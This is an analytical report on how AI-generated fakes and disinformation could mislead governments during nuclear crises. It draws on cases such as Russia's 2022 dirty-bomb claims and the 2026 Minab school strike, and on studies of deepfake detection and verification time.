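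Her fear that a deepfake could convince a leader that a nuclear strike is under way faces a strong objection, which is that a false video would not trigger the dedicated infrared satellites and radars that detect missiles. These systems send their data to command posts through closed channels that do not take in social media. If a president saw a convincing video of incoming missiles and asked about it, officers could answer that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any.

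Hawaii's false alarm of January 2018 shows how useful this separation can be. State officials mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it, but the US military had confirmed to them within a few minutes that there was no launch. The alert frightened the public but could not create a missile track. Closed channels offer less protection against errors that begin inside them, such as the test-data error of November 1979.

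Sensors also cannot settle every question, and a fake might change how officers interpret an ambiguous signal. Suppose a radar track is ten times as likely to appear during an attack as at other times. On a calm day, officers might put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000 before the track appears and 1 to 100 afterwards, a probability of about 1 per cent. If a fake declaration of war had already raised their starting odds to 1 to 10, the same track would bring their estimate to even odds, a probability of 50 per cent.

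Checking social media for confirmation could make this worse. If an official finds the fake declaration there and treats it as new evidence that triples the odds, the probability rises to 75 per cent, even though the official has counted the same fake twice. A second, independent sensor would correct much of the mistake. If it is as reliable as the one in the earlier example and detects nothing, the probability drops to about 14 per cent. The objection to Dumbacher's argument is therefore strongest when officers have time to wait for that sensor and give its result more weight than the video.

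Fakes could also affect decisions that do not depend on missile warning. Dumbacher suggests that a leader might mistake Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on an American ally, or believe a false report of a dirty bomb. Early-warning satellites would be little help with a bomb brought in by truck. A leader might also order a first strike because of a supposed atrocity, without any sign of incoming missiles.

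The protection also varies between countries. In a study for NTI, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) write that commercial technology could improve confidence in warning but also create new routes to nuclear use. But India and Pakistan lack warning networks comparable to those of the United States and Russia, and missiles fired between them would arrive within minutes. In 2008 Pakistan put its air force on alert because of a telephone call, without radar evidence of an attack.

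## How fakes mislead both sides about each other

A false report can lead a government into three mistakes about an adversary. It may believe in an attack that is not happening. It may misread the intent behind a real event, such as an exercise or a speech. Or it may dismiss something true, such as a warning of an attack or a sincere promise that none is coming. Fakes can cause this last mistake even when nobody believes them, because people who expect fakes start to doubt genuine evidence.

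Officials in the other capital see each mistake differently, because they know what their own forces are doing but not what the rival has seen. In the table, A and B are imaginary rivals, and A always makes the mistake.

| A's mistake | What A thinks it is doing | How it looks to B |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a fake video of an attack by B | Defending itself | A is preparing for war without provocation |
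| Taking B's routine exercise for the start of an invasion | Refusing to be caught by surprise | A is using the exercise as a pretext |
| Dismissing B's true statement that it will not attack | Seeing through a lie | A has rejected the truth, perhaps because it has already decided to fight |

A government cannot protect itself by always assuming the worst. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr point out in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* that misjudging a rival's motives is dangerous either way, because concessions to an aggressive state can invite further aggression, while threats against a frightened one can start a spiral of escalation.

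### How much a video should change a leader's mind

Suppose that officials put the chance that a rival is attacking at 2 per cent. A video then appears online that seems to show missiles hitting a border base. If the attack were real, somebody would probably film it, so the chance of seeing such a video is 0.8. If there were no attack, the chance is only 0.05, because convincing fakes are rare. The probability of an attack, given the video, is

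(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

Now suppose fakes become easy to make, and a video like this appears in 40 per cent of crises without an attack. The same formula gives about 0.04. Counting cases in 1,000 such crises helps show why.

| In 1,000 crises | Fakes are rare | Fakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, and a video appears | 16 | 16 |
| No attack, but a video appears | 49 | 392 |
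| Chance of an attack when a video appears | 25% | 4% |

A leader who still uses the old rate will put the chance of attack at 25 per cent when it is really 4 per cent. The leader will also reach that estimate more often, because a video now appears in 408 crises out of 1,000 instead of 65. That estimate is below the action thresholds in the earlier examples, but other evidence may raise it above them. If a report of troop movements is four times as likely before an attack as at other times, it raises the mistaken estimate from 25 to 57 per cent and the correct one from 4 to 14 per cent.

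Another leader might decide to ignore all video and stay at 2 per cent. When fakes were rare, this would have been a serious error, because the video should have raised the estimate to 25 per cent. Now ignoring an ordinary clip makes little difference. The danger is that the leader will also ignore unusually good footage. For example, several people might film the same explosion from different places, with matching landmarks. If such footage appears in half of real attacks and in only 0.5 per cent of the other crises, it should raise the estimate to about 67 per cent.

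Nobody knows the real rates, and they would change during a crisis, because an enemy who wants to deceive will release fakes when people are most likely to believe them. Fakes also appear during real attacks, but this hardly affects the estimate. If the chance of a video during a real attack rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the estimate would still be about 4 per cent. The leader mostly needs to know how often such videos appear when there has been no attack.

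### How one side's reaction becomes the other side's evidence

A fake can do more harm once somebody reacts to it, because the reaction is real. Suppose A believes the video and moves its mobile missiles out of their bases. B's satellites record the movement. B thinks A is nine times as likely to move its missiles if it is planning an attack as if it is not, so B's estimate of the chance that A will attack rises from 2 to about 16 per cent. B raises its own alert, and A's satellites record that. If A also thinks B is nine times as likely to raise its alert when planning an attack as when not, A's estimate of the chance that B will attack rises from 25 to 75 per cent.

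The video was fake, but the military movements both governments observed were real, and each could show its satellite pictures to allies as proof of the other's preparations. If A's analysts now expose the video, A will still see B on alert, and by the same reasoning will put the chance of an attack at 16 per cent instead of returning to 2 per cent.

A's remaining error is to treat B's alert as independent evidence when A caused it. B would probably have raised its alert after A's missiles moved, whether or not it planned to attack. If the chance of an alert is 0.9 when B intends to attack and 0.8 when it does not, the alert should raise A's estimate of the chance that B intends to attack only from 2 to 2.2 per cent. The analysts watching B need to know what their own forces have just done to make this correction. In 2008, the hoax telephone call to Pakistan's president led to a real air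 force alert, and American officials then worried that Pakistan might strike India first.

A government may also spread a falsehood to look determined and frighten the other side into giving way. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke warn in *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects* that such claims can lead an adversary to escalate instead. The claims alarm the adversary's public, so its leaders fear looking weak unless they respond. People in the country that spread the falsehood may believe it too, which makes it harder for their own leaders to back down.

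### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims, October 2022

On 23 October 2022, eight months into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts about an alleged Ukrainian plan to use a dirty bomb. The next day Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov said that two Ukrainian organisations had instructions to build one and the work was in its final stage. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022), he added that Kyiv planned to accuse Russia of using a weapon of mass destruction.

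The United States, Britain and France quickly called the allegation false and warned Russia against using it as a pretext for escalation. NATO's secretary general said Russia might be preparing its own attack to blame on Ukraine. Each side was therefore accusing the other of nearly the same plot. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear specialist, wrote in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (2022) that there was never any evidence for the Russian claim.

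Polina Sinovets thinks President Putin wanted to justify in advance his own possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, according to Drollette's summary of her argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Introduction*, 2026). She thinks he also hoped to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river from Kherson, where Ukrainian forces threatened to trap them.

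CSIS's *Six Days in October* considers five explanations, several of which could be true at once:

- Putin was preparing to use a nuclear weapon and wanted a pretext.
- The claims were a veiled nuclear threat.
- Russian officials sincerely believed that Ukraine might use a dirty bomb.
- The Kremlin wanted to frighten Russians into supporting the war.
- The claims were a distraction from other Russian activity.

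CSIS finds that both preparation for nuclear use and sincere belief fit much of the evidence, including Moscow's diplomatic effort and its announcement that Russian troops were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. It considers a veiled threat less likely, because Moscow made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of Russia's nuclear forces.

Other observers favoured explanations that CSIS considers weaker or hard to test. Clark (2022), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, thought Russia probably wanted to force concessions from Ukraine and intimidate NATO. Analysts quoted in SpaceWar's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) saw the claims as an attempt to stoke fear of escalation or simply as a distraction. An assessment in the Kyiv Post called an imminent Russian dirty-bomb attack unlikely and noted that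 Moscow had made similar accusations since the start of the invasion. If Russia made such claims regularly, another one was weak evidence of either a Ukrainian bomb or a Russian plan to use one.

The timing partly supports Sinovets. The warnings began as Russian troops were starting to cross the river, when they were most exposed. But the warnings ended abruptly on 28 October, 12 days before Russia completed the withdrawal from Kherson city. Moscow may have achieved its aim by then, or given up on it. American officials later said that pressure from India and China had helped deter Putin from using nuclear weapons.

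Sinovets's claim that the campaign included deepfakes is hard to confirm. The day-by-day CSIS account lists telephone calls, speeches, letters and a missile exercise, but no deepfakes.

If Russian officials really feared a dirty bomb, they believed in an attack that nobody was preparing and dismissed truthful Western denials. If they were lying, Western governments were right to reject the claim but still had to work out why Russia had made it. President Biden said on 25 October that he did not know whether Russia was planning an attack to blame on Ukraine. Two days later, Putin said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. He may have meant it, but after a week of false accusations Western leaders had little reason to trust him.

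Washington responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy. In earlier crises it had shown resolve with bomber patrols, alerts and missile tests, but CSIS argues that a rival who really fears an attack may see such steps as confirmation that one is coming. The American response therefore suited both main possibilities, that Russia was bluffing or that it was frightened, because it gave a warning without new military movements that could increase Russia's fear.

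### The Minab school and the liar's dividend

In 2018 the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss true evidence as fake because others know that fakes exist. They don't need to make a fake themselves, because other people's fakes have already made the evidence less convincing.

In the earlier example, a video was 16 times as likely if the event was real when fakes were rare, but only twice as likely when they were cheap. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government bombed a hospital, and then sees a genuine video of the attack. The observer's estimate rises to 87 per cent if fakes are rare but only to 46 per cent if they are cheap, which makes it easier for the government to deny the attack.

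The strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 led to several such disputes. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Hindustan Times' *Investigation* presents two images as evidence of a strike: a satellite image of the damaged school and a still from a video that, according to experts who spoke to Reuters, appears to show an American Tomahawk missile hitting close by. The cause may have been old information. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military intelligence record had not been updated.

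In July, President Trump dismissed the evidence of American responsibility for the Minab strike, saying it was AI-generated. Zhang (2026) notes in *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* that internal Pentagon investigations had also pointed to the United States. Trump may have believed what he said, since he had seen fake footage of an American carrier in March. Whether he was mistaken or lying, the existence of fakes made it easier for him to deny responsibility. Nobody has measured how many people accepted his denial.

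Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad had made a similar claim much earlier. Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and these accounts called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, by Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani (2026), reports that investigators later confirmed the photograph was authentic.

Iranian officials had helped create these doubts. On the evening of the strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a real photograph of the school beside a picture of a bloodstained pink backpack. *Iran, il bombardamento di Minab e il caso dello zaino AI* (2026), an article on the Italian news site Open, reports that Google's detection tool found an AI watermark in the backpack picture, and argues that the fake gave deniers an excuse to reject the real evidence. Grok, the AI chatbot on X, wrongly identified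 genuine videos of the attack as footage of a 2021 bombing in Kabul.

On 3 March the journalist Harmeet Singh posted an AI-generated picture of the children's funeral. He later said he had shared it "symbolically" to convey the scale of the tragedy. By then the Italian newspaper *Il Messaggero* had presented it as real in a Facebook post shared more than 8,700 times, according to Open's *Strage di Minab, la verità sulla foto commovente del funerale delle bambine* (2026). Full Fact's *Fake image of Iranian children's funeral shared online by MP* exposed the same picture and also pointed readers to satellite evidence of strikes around the school. A reader who learns only that the picture is fake may conclude that the strike never happened.

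Some early doubt was reasonable, because the Iranian government lies about killings it carries out. HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel, objected in *"Iran Says School Massacre" and the Media Repeats* (2026) that news outlets had repeated casualty figures from Iranian state media before anyone could verify them. But the article also treated the strike as Israeli, and later evidence pointed to the United States. Distrust of Tehran became a weaker reason for doubt as independent evidence accumulated.

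Disputes like this can damage later communication between the two governments. After Trump's false statement, Iranian officials who know that the school was hit have reason to distrust other American statements, including a future promise not to attack. The embassy's fake gives American officials reason to distrust Iranian evidence, including a future report of real casualties.

A true warning can also fail because people do not trust whoever sends it. During the war of June 2025, Israel told residents of parts of Tehran to leave before strikes. Rigot describes vague or inaccurate instructions, some arriving at night during a communications blackout, and AI-generated alerts and forged official messages that circulated alongside real ones. Residents could not easily tell which warnings to follow. Many Iranians also assumed that their government was exaggerating the danger until they saw the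 damage themselves.

### Lin's three hypothetical crises

Herbert Lin has imagined three scenarios in which AI-made falsehoods might contribute to nuclear escalation. They involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. A newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the scenarios "hypothetical, yet plausible". They are thought experiments, so they cannot show how likely such an escalation is.

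Drollette writes that in all three, AI shapes what leaders perceive, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear states send each other about their intentions. According to the Genetic Literacy Project excerpt from his article, analysts would have to treat many plausible false leads as potentially meaningful. Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* says language models also give more people the means to deceive, so a third party could provoke a crisis that neither government wants.

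The three errors would take a different form in each setting. In a hypothetical example that does not come from Lin's article, a fake recording has Taiwan's president privately promising to declare independence. Taipei would deny it, but Beijing would expect a denial whether the recording was real or not, so it would learn little from one. If China then sent ships towards the island, Taipei might conclude that Beijing had made the recording as a pretext.

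A fake sign of war preparations has already appeared in Korea. In August 2017, President Trump tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded" should North Korea act unwisely. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, later told a Senate committee that Trump's tweets about North Korea could lead to a miscalculation. That September, false text messages told American military families and civilian staff in South Korea to evacuate. Governments may move their civilians before starting a war, so North Korea could have read a real evacuation as a sign of an imminent attack. The US command in South Korea denied the messages before they had any known military effect.

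NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 is the closest precedent for Lin's European crisis. NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the Western alert in response. An American presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the officers had acted correctly, but from instinct and without knowing how worried Moscow might be. Historians still dispute how much Soviet leaders feared an attack. A fake video of NATO troops crossing the border during such an exercise would be dangerous because the real troops, aircraft and coded messages would make it more believable.

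### Experiments on false information and escalation

The ideal experiment would give decision-makers the same crisis, show a fake to a random half of them, and compare how many in each group chose to attack. The best-known studies test narrower questions or related ones.

In 2003 Steven Kull and colleagues combined American polls of more than 3,300 respondents that asked about three false beliefs: that investigators had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that they had found evidence of close links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that world opinion favoured the American invasion. Support for the war was 23 per cent among people with none of these beliefs, 53 per cent with one, 78 per cent with two and 86 per cent with all three. This was not an experiment, however, and people who already supported the war may have been readier to accept claims that justified it.

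In a 2020 experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick randomly assigned about 2,000 people in Britain to watch either a short deepfake of Barack Obama or a longer version that revealed the trick. About one in six of those who saw a deceptive clip believed it. More than a third were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full version, and uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. The experiment suggests that fakes may spread doubt more often than belief, but it did not involve a military crisis, and the participants had no decision to make.

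Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read the politician's statement dismissing the report as false. These denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. That is evidence against the strongest fears about the liar's dividend. However, the experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, and the result might differ now that viewers have more reason to doubt what they see.

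Wargames come closer to a leader's decision. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to hacking, and some received a way to hack the enemy's. Fear and uncertainty about their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence that they could hack the enemy's systems was more dangerous because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability also led some players to automate decisions or delegate them in advance. The players worried about corrupted systems, not false videos, but the results weaken the assumption that doubt about information alone leads to a first strike.

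Measuring the direct effect of a fake would take a large sample. If 30 per cent of people would choose force without seeing the fake video and 40 per cent after seeing it, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many people is easy for a survey of the public but difficult when the participants must be senior officials.

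### Signals that cost something

Leaders know that their rivals lie, so they may pay little attention to videos and public statements. According to the political scientist James Fearon, a signal is most credible when a bluffing state would be unwilling to send it. Moving a division to the border is expensive, and a public promise to fight can embarrass a leader who backs down. A fake video costs almost nothing, so a sensible leader should wait to see whether troops, aircraft or missiles are moving.

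Good evidence supports part of this reply. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave current and former members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical crisis and found that both military mobilisation and public threats made an adversary seem more determined. But members with different general views of foreign policy differed considerably in how credible they found these signals. Two leaders could therefore see the same mobilisation and draw different conclusions.

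In October 2022 American officials watched Russia's nuclear forces as well as its statements. They were reassured to see no unusual movements, but they continued to worry about nuclear use. Russia's annual nuclear exercise on 26 October included real missile launches. These were expensive, but Russia held the exercise every year, so officials could learn little from the launches about its plans for Ukraine.

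An adversary can also mistake a real physical signal for a greater threat than the sender intends. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr write that Soviet crews took the charges for a possible attack, and that one officer's opposition prevented a nuclear response from one submarine.

Fakes can also imitate reports of costly signals. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data appeared to show a British and a Dutch warship sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. Russia could have checked with radar, but a journalist or a government without sensors in the area might have believed the track. Five days later, the British ship did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had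 fired warning shots. The false track would have been harder to reject if the ship had already been at sea nearby.

Relying on costly signals also works better for threats than for reassurance. Missiles can leave their bases within hours, but withdrawing an army may take weeks, so a government that wants to calm its rival quickly may have little to offer except words. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr particularly worry that states' growing use of denials, some of them implausible, will undermine trust in diplomatic messages during a crisis. Reassurance is more convincing when it includes a fact the other side can check, as when Pranab Mukherjee told Condoleezza Rice in 2008 that he would not be in Calcutta if India were preparing for war.

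## When checking takes longer than deciding

Verification time is the time needed to establish whether a report, recording or message is authentic. A fake is most dangerous when verification time is longer than the leader's decision time. A false video of a burning warship does little harm if the navy can reach the captain in two minutes and the president has ten to decide. It could mislead a president who has only one minute, or one who has an hour if the ship is keeping radio silence.

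Faster staff work can make this worse if software passes a clip up the chain of command sooner but nobody can check it sooner. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in March 2026 that compressed timelines and noisy data can together increase uncertainty in war. It added that commanders may find it hard to tell foreign interference from a fault in their own complex systems. An officer who sees a strange report may have to work out both whether the event happened and whether the software is broken.

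The deadline for checking a video depends on whether the decision based on it can be reversed. A leader can put aircraft on alert because of an unverified video and stand them down later, but cannot undo a missile strike. A deceiver can also choose when to release a fake, and one released ten minutes before an ultimatum expires may only need to go undetected for those ten minutes.

### From a telephone call to a street map

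Asking the supposed source is usually the fastest check. It works best when the claim concerns one's own side, as when President Trump called a general about the Abraham Lincoln. Another government may be slower to reach, as Condoleezza Rice found when she tried to call Pranab Mukherjee in 2008. If the source is an adversary, its denial is weak evidence.

Reading a watermark takes seconds with the right tool. The news agency AFP found SynthID, Google's invisible marker, in a fake satellite image from the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. The marker is good evidence that Google's software made or altered a picture, but the event shown may still be real, as with the sharpened photograph of the American pilot. Failing to find it proves little, because other generators do not add SynthID. A propagandist could even run an enemy's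 genuine photograph through a Google tool to add the marker and make the photograph look fake.

A detector is software that looks for traces of AI generation and returns a score, often within seconds or minutes. It cannot expose an old clip with a false caption, because the clip is a real recording.

Comparing satellite images can settle claims about large objects such as runways and radars. During a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures of the civilian terminal on fire appeared online. The satellite company Vantor told AFP that its images helped confirm the pictures were fake. This check takes hours if a satellite is due overhead and the sky is clear, and much longer if the images are not for sale.

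Locating the scene is often the slowest check, but it can expose old footage as well as AI fakes. Investigators match buildings, signs and hills in a clip with maps and street photographs, then use shadows or weather to estimate when it was filmed. They may recognise a famous skyline in minutes but need days to locate an empty field. These last two checks can therefore come in either order.

Backlogs also delay answers. Ten analysts who spend 30 minutes on each clip can check 20 an hour, so if 100 arrive at once, the last answer comes after five hours. New York Times reporters found about eight new AI fakes a day in the first two weeks of the Iran war. Such a team could easily check that many, but it would also have to check real clips, because analysts don't know in advance which ones are fake.

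### How often people and detectors are wrong

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked an estimated 118 student volunteers to judge whether silent five-second clips of people speaking in public were real or fake. Seven recent AI generators had made the fakes. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real videos but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes.

The paper calls the second figure near chance, which is a little harsh. The volunteers called 24 per cent of real videos fake, so they were more than twice as likely to suspect a fake video as a real one. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, they would be right about 64 per cent of the time. They typically answered in less than ten seconds, without sound and without looking anything up, so the result only measures how well they could spot fakes at a glance.

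*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine earlier studies of fake faces, many of which found that untrained people performed close to chance on high-quality fakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), however, 24 participants judged whether a clip really showed a named person, and were right 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent of the time on fakes. The sample was small and the study used different clips, so the result doesn't establish that knowing the speaker helps. Senator Ben Cardin's experience suggests caution, since the impostor he spoke to looked and sounded right and aroused suspicion by the questions he asked.

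Researchers often score a detector by how frequently it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing gives a score of 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 on a test set with similar kinds of face manipulation, but between 44 and 70 on the new videos, which were unlike their training data.

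| Generator | Fakes that people spotted | Scores of the nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 14–67 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 29–88 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 21–77 |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 61–84 |

People and software failed on different videos. The volunteers suspected the LTX clips hardly more often than real ones, yet three detectors scored about 80 on them. People did fairly well on the Grok Imagine clips, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50, meaning they tended to rate the real videos as more likely to be fake. A person and a detector may therefore do better together, if the person forms a view before seeing the detector's score.

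Fakes from social media are also hard to detect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected videos, audio and images that users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Freely available detectors lost about half their earlier scores, and none scored above 58. Commercial detectors did better, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90 per cent accuracy in that test, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that the results were markedly lower than the sellers' marketing claims. Both papers describe the same test, which used the versions available in December 2024, so newer products may do better.

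The people who labelled the collection were more consistent. The team's leader reviewed a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label in 7 to 9 per cent of cases, but over "real" versus "fake" in at most 2.1 per cent. The labellers searched for original recordings and read fact-checkers' reports rather than relying on appearance alone. They also discarded the items they could not settle, which partly explains the agreement but is not an option for a leader who has to judge a crucial video in a crisis.

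### How many fakes come to light in time

Suppose that investigators expose half of the remaining fakes every two hours. The share they have exposed after t hours is

share exposed = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 2)

| Time available | Share exposed |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes, the leader's decision time in the baseline example | 6% |
| 15 minutes | 8% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 87.5% |
| 24 hours | more than 99.9% |

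The two-hour rate is invented, but the calculation shows why fact-checkers who seem effective to a newspaper reader can seem useless to a president. To expose 90 per cent of fakes within 15 minutes, they would have to expose half of the remaining fakes every four and a half minutes, about 27 times as fast.

In practice, investigators would expose some fakes faster than others. Suppose that half of the fakes reuse old clips and go undetected with a half-life of 20 minutes, while the other half are new AI scenes with a half-life of 12 hours. Investigators then expose 21 per cent of all the fakes within 15 minutes, but only 65 per cent within six hours. The fakes still unexposed after the first hour are mostly new AI scenes.

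The lack of a correction is also weak evidence at first, so a leader learns almost nothing when an adviser says after 15 minutes that nobody has debunked a video. Suppose the video is as likely to be fake as real, and investigators never wrongly call a real one fake. If nobody has exposed it after 15 minutes at the original two-hour rate, the chance that it is fake has fallen only from 50 to 48 per cent. After six hours without exposure, the chance is 11 per cent.

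### Ten copies of one fake

Circular reporting can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose that officials put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100, and that each independent report triples the odds. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability to 99.8 per cent. If all ten copy one video, they triple the odds only once, and the probability is about 3 per cent. An officer who suspects some copying and counts the ten as four independent reports would still put the probability at 45 per cent.

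Copies can look like independent reports because people translate, crop or describe the original. Asking each reporter for the original file or the name of a witness may reveal that they all have the same source, but it takes time. As a rough rule, staff in a hurry can count all reports without a known origin as one report until somebody finds a second origin.

The same caution applies to detectors. The nine in the *DF26* test were trained on the same collection of faces, and eight of them scored below 50 on videos from Veo 3.1. If several such detectors agree that a video is real, it may be because they all failed to learn the same thing. A ship captain's report and a satellite picture would support each other better, because a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other.

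### Hawaii, the Pentagon and the Tehran Times

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 went out at 8:07 a.m. The worker who sent it later said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack. According to the US Federal Communications Commission, the state's emergency management agency had confirmed with US Pacific Command by 8:10 that there was no missile. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but did not send one to people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff had no correction ready and contacted federal officials about how to send one.

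Checking the alert took about three minutes, and telling everyone it was false took another 35. A missile from North Korea would have needed about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so residents who relied on their phones would have learned the truth only after the missile was due to hit. The mistake involved no AI or deliberate deception. The false alert also came through an official channel, so people had more reason to believe it than an anonymous video.

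On 22 May 2023, social media accounts shared an apparently AI-generated picture of smoke beside a building, claiming it showed an explosion at or near the Pentagon. One account imitated the Bloomberg news service. CNN reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by about 80 points between 10:06 and 10:10 a.m. and had recovered by 10:13. The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, publicly denied at 10:27 that there had been an explosion.

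Investigators noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the barriers in front of it and that the building did not look like the Pentagon. Nobody else had posted a picture of the explosion, although many people would have seen a real one. Stock prices recovered 14 minutes before the official denial, so some traders must have doubted the story by then. Traders could reverse their mistake by buying shares back, but a military strike cannot be reversed.

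The Tehran Times image of early March 2026 took more work to check. The newspaper posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X, claiming they showed the destruction of American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that the base was in Bahrain and that somebody had used AI to alter a Google Earth image from 2025. Cars were in exactly the same positions in the authentic picture and the supposed picture of the damage. By contrast, a fake image of a painted decoy aircraft in Iran had gibberish in place of coordinates, which a reader could notice without finding an original.

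The Tehran Times image attracted millions of views in several languages, but The Straits Times does not say how long researchers took to expose it. As in Hawaii, the time needed to check depended on whom a person could ask. An American commander could have asked the base whether its radar was working, while an outside researcher had to find the matching picture and study the parked cars.

### Waiting for satellite pictures

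Outside checks became slower during the 2026 war. By mid-March, Planet Labs, which runs the world's largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, had extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to an AFP report cited by The Decoder. The delay covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases. Vantor was also blocking images of American and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders.

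Suppose a false picture of a destroyed base appears on Monday. With a four-day delay, a researcher might get a genuine picture from that day by Friday. With a two-week delay, the researcher has to wait until the Monday after next, by which time the story may have shaped a parliamentary debate. If Vantor withholds all pictures of the site, its archive won't help either.

The change made no difference to decisions leaders had to make within minutes or hours, because four days was already far too long. It mattered more for decisions made over a week or two, such as whether to join a campaign or accept a ceasefire. Governments with their own satellites could avoid the delay, but journalists, legislators and smaller states often had to wait, and they can pressure leaders who know the truth.

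Researchers exposed the Tehran Times image by matching it with one from the previous year, without needing a new satellite image. The delay in satellite images made it harder to show that a site was undamaged, but people could still find the original of an altered picture. The delay may also have had a military benefit, since up-to-date images can help an enemy assess its strikes and choose new targets.

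### The NATO planning exercise

The most direct reported test of deepfakes on military staff comes from Reality Defender, an American company that sells detectors. Rauschenbach, who heads its public-sector business, describes the late 2025 exercise in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. The participants were experienced operational planners, the officers who turn a government's aims into military plans. They received trusted analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with misleading AI analysis and a news video that the company had fabricated.

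According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video, and once ordered military action against a fictional region. She concludes that deepfakes and time pressure together lead to poor decisions.

The account doesn't include the number of participants, a comparison group or a measured error rate. Without groups that saw the same reports but no fake, or that had more time, nobody can tell how much the fake or the deadline affected the planners' decisions to order action. Exercises also bias players towards action, as League and Dawson observed of wargames. A stronger test would randomly assign planners to four groups, combining fake or no fake with a short or long deadline, and count how many in each group ordered an attack.

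NATO's published accounts do not supply these missing details. Rauschenbach names Allied Command Transformation, which develops NATO's future capabilities, and the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) as the organisations involved. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) describes demonstrations in Istanbul of secure communications, defences against drones and mine clearance, but mentions no deepfake experiment. Neither does NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025). The experiment may have taken place at another event, since the programme also held events in Canada and Portugal.

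NATO may have results that it has not released. NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Cognitive Warfare*, a report on research into how adversaries manipulate judgement, lists 20 projects as of April 2025, only six of them publicly releasable. That report predates the exercise, however. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds that planners were no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes. The company's post reports no such comparison.

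If the account is accurate, it also raises doubts about the company's recommended remedy. The planners already had correct reports that contradicted the video. A detector might have helped by discrediting the video directly, but planners could have ignored its warning too. A rule against ordering an attack until a second source confirms the threat would have addressed the mistake even if the detector failed.

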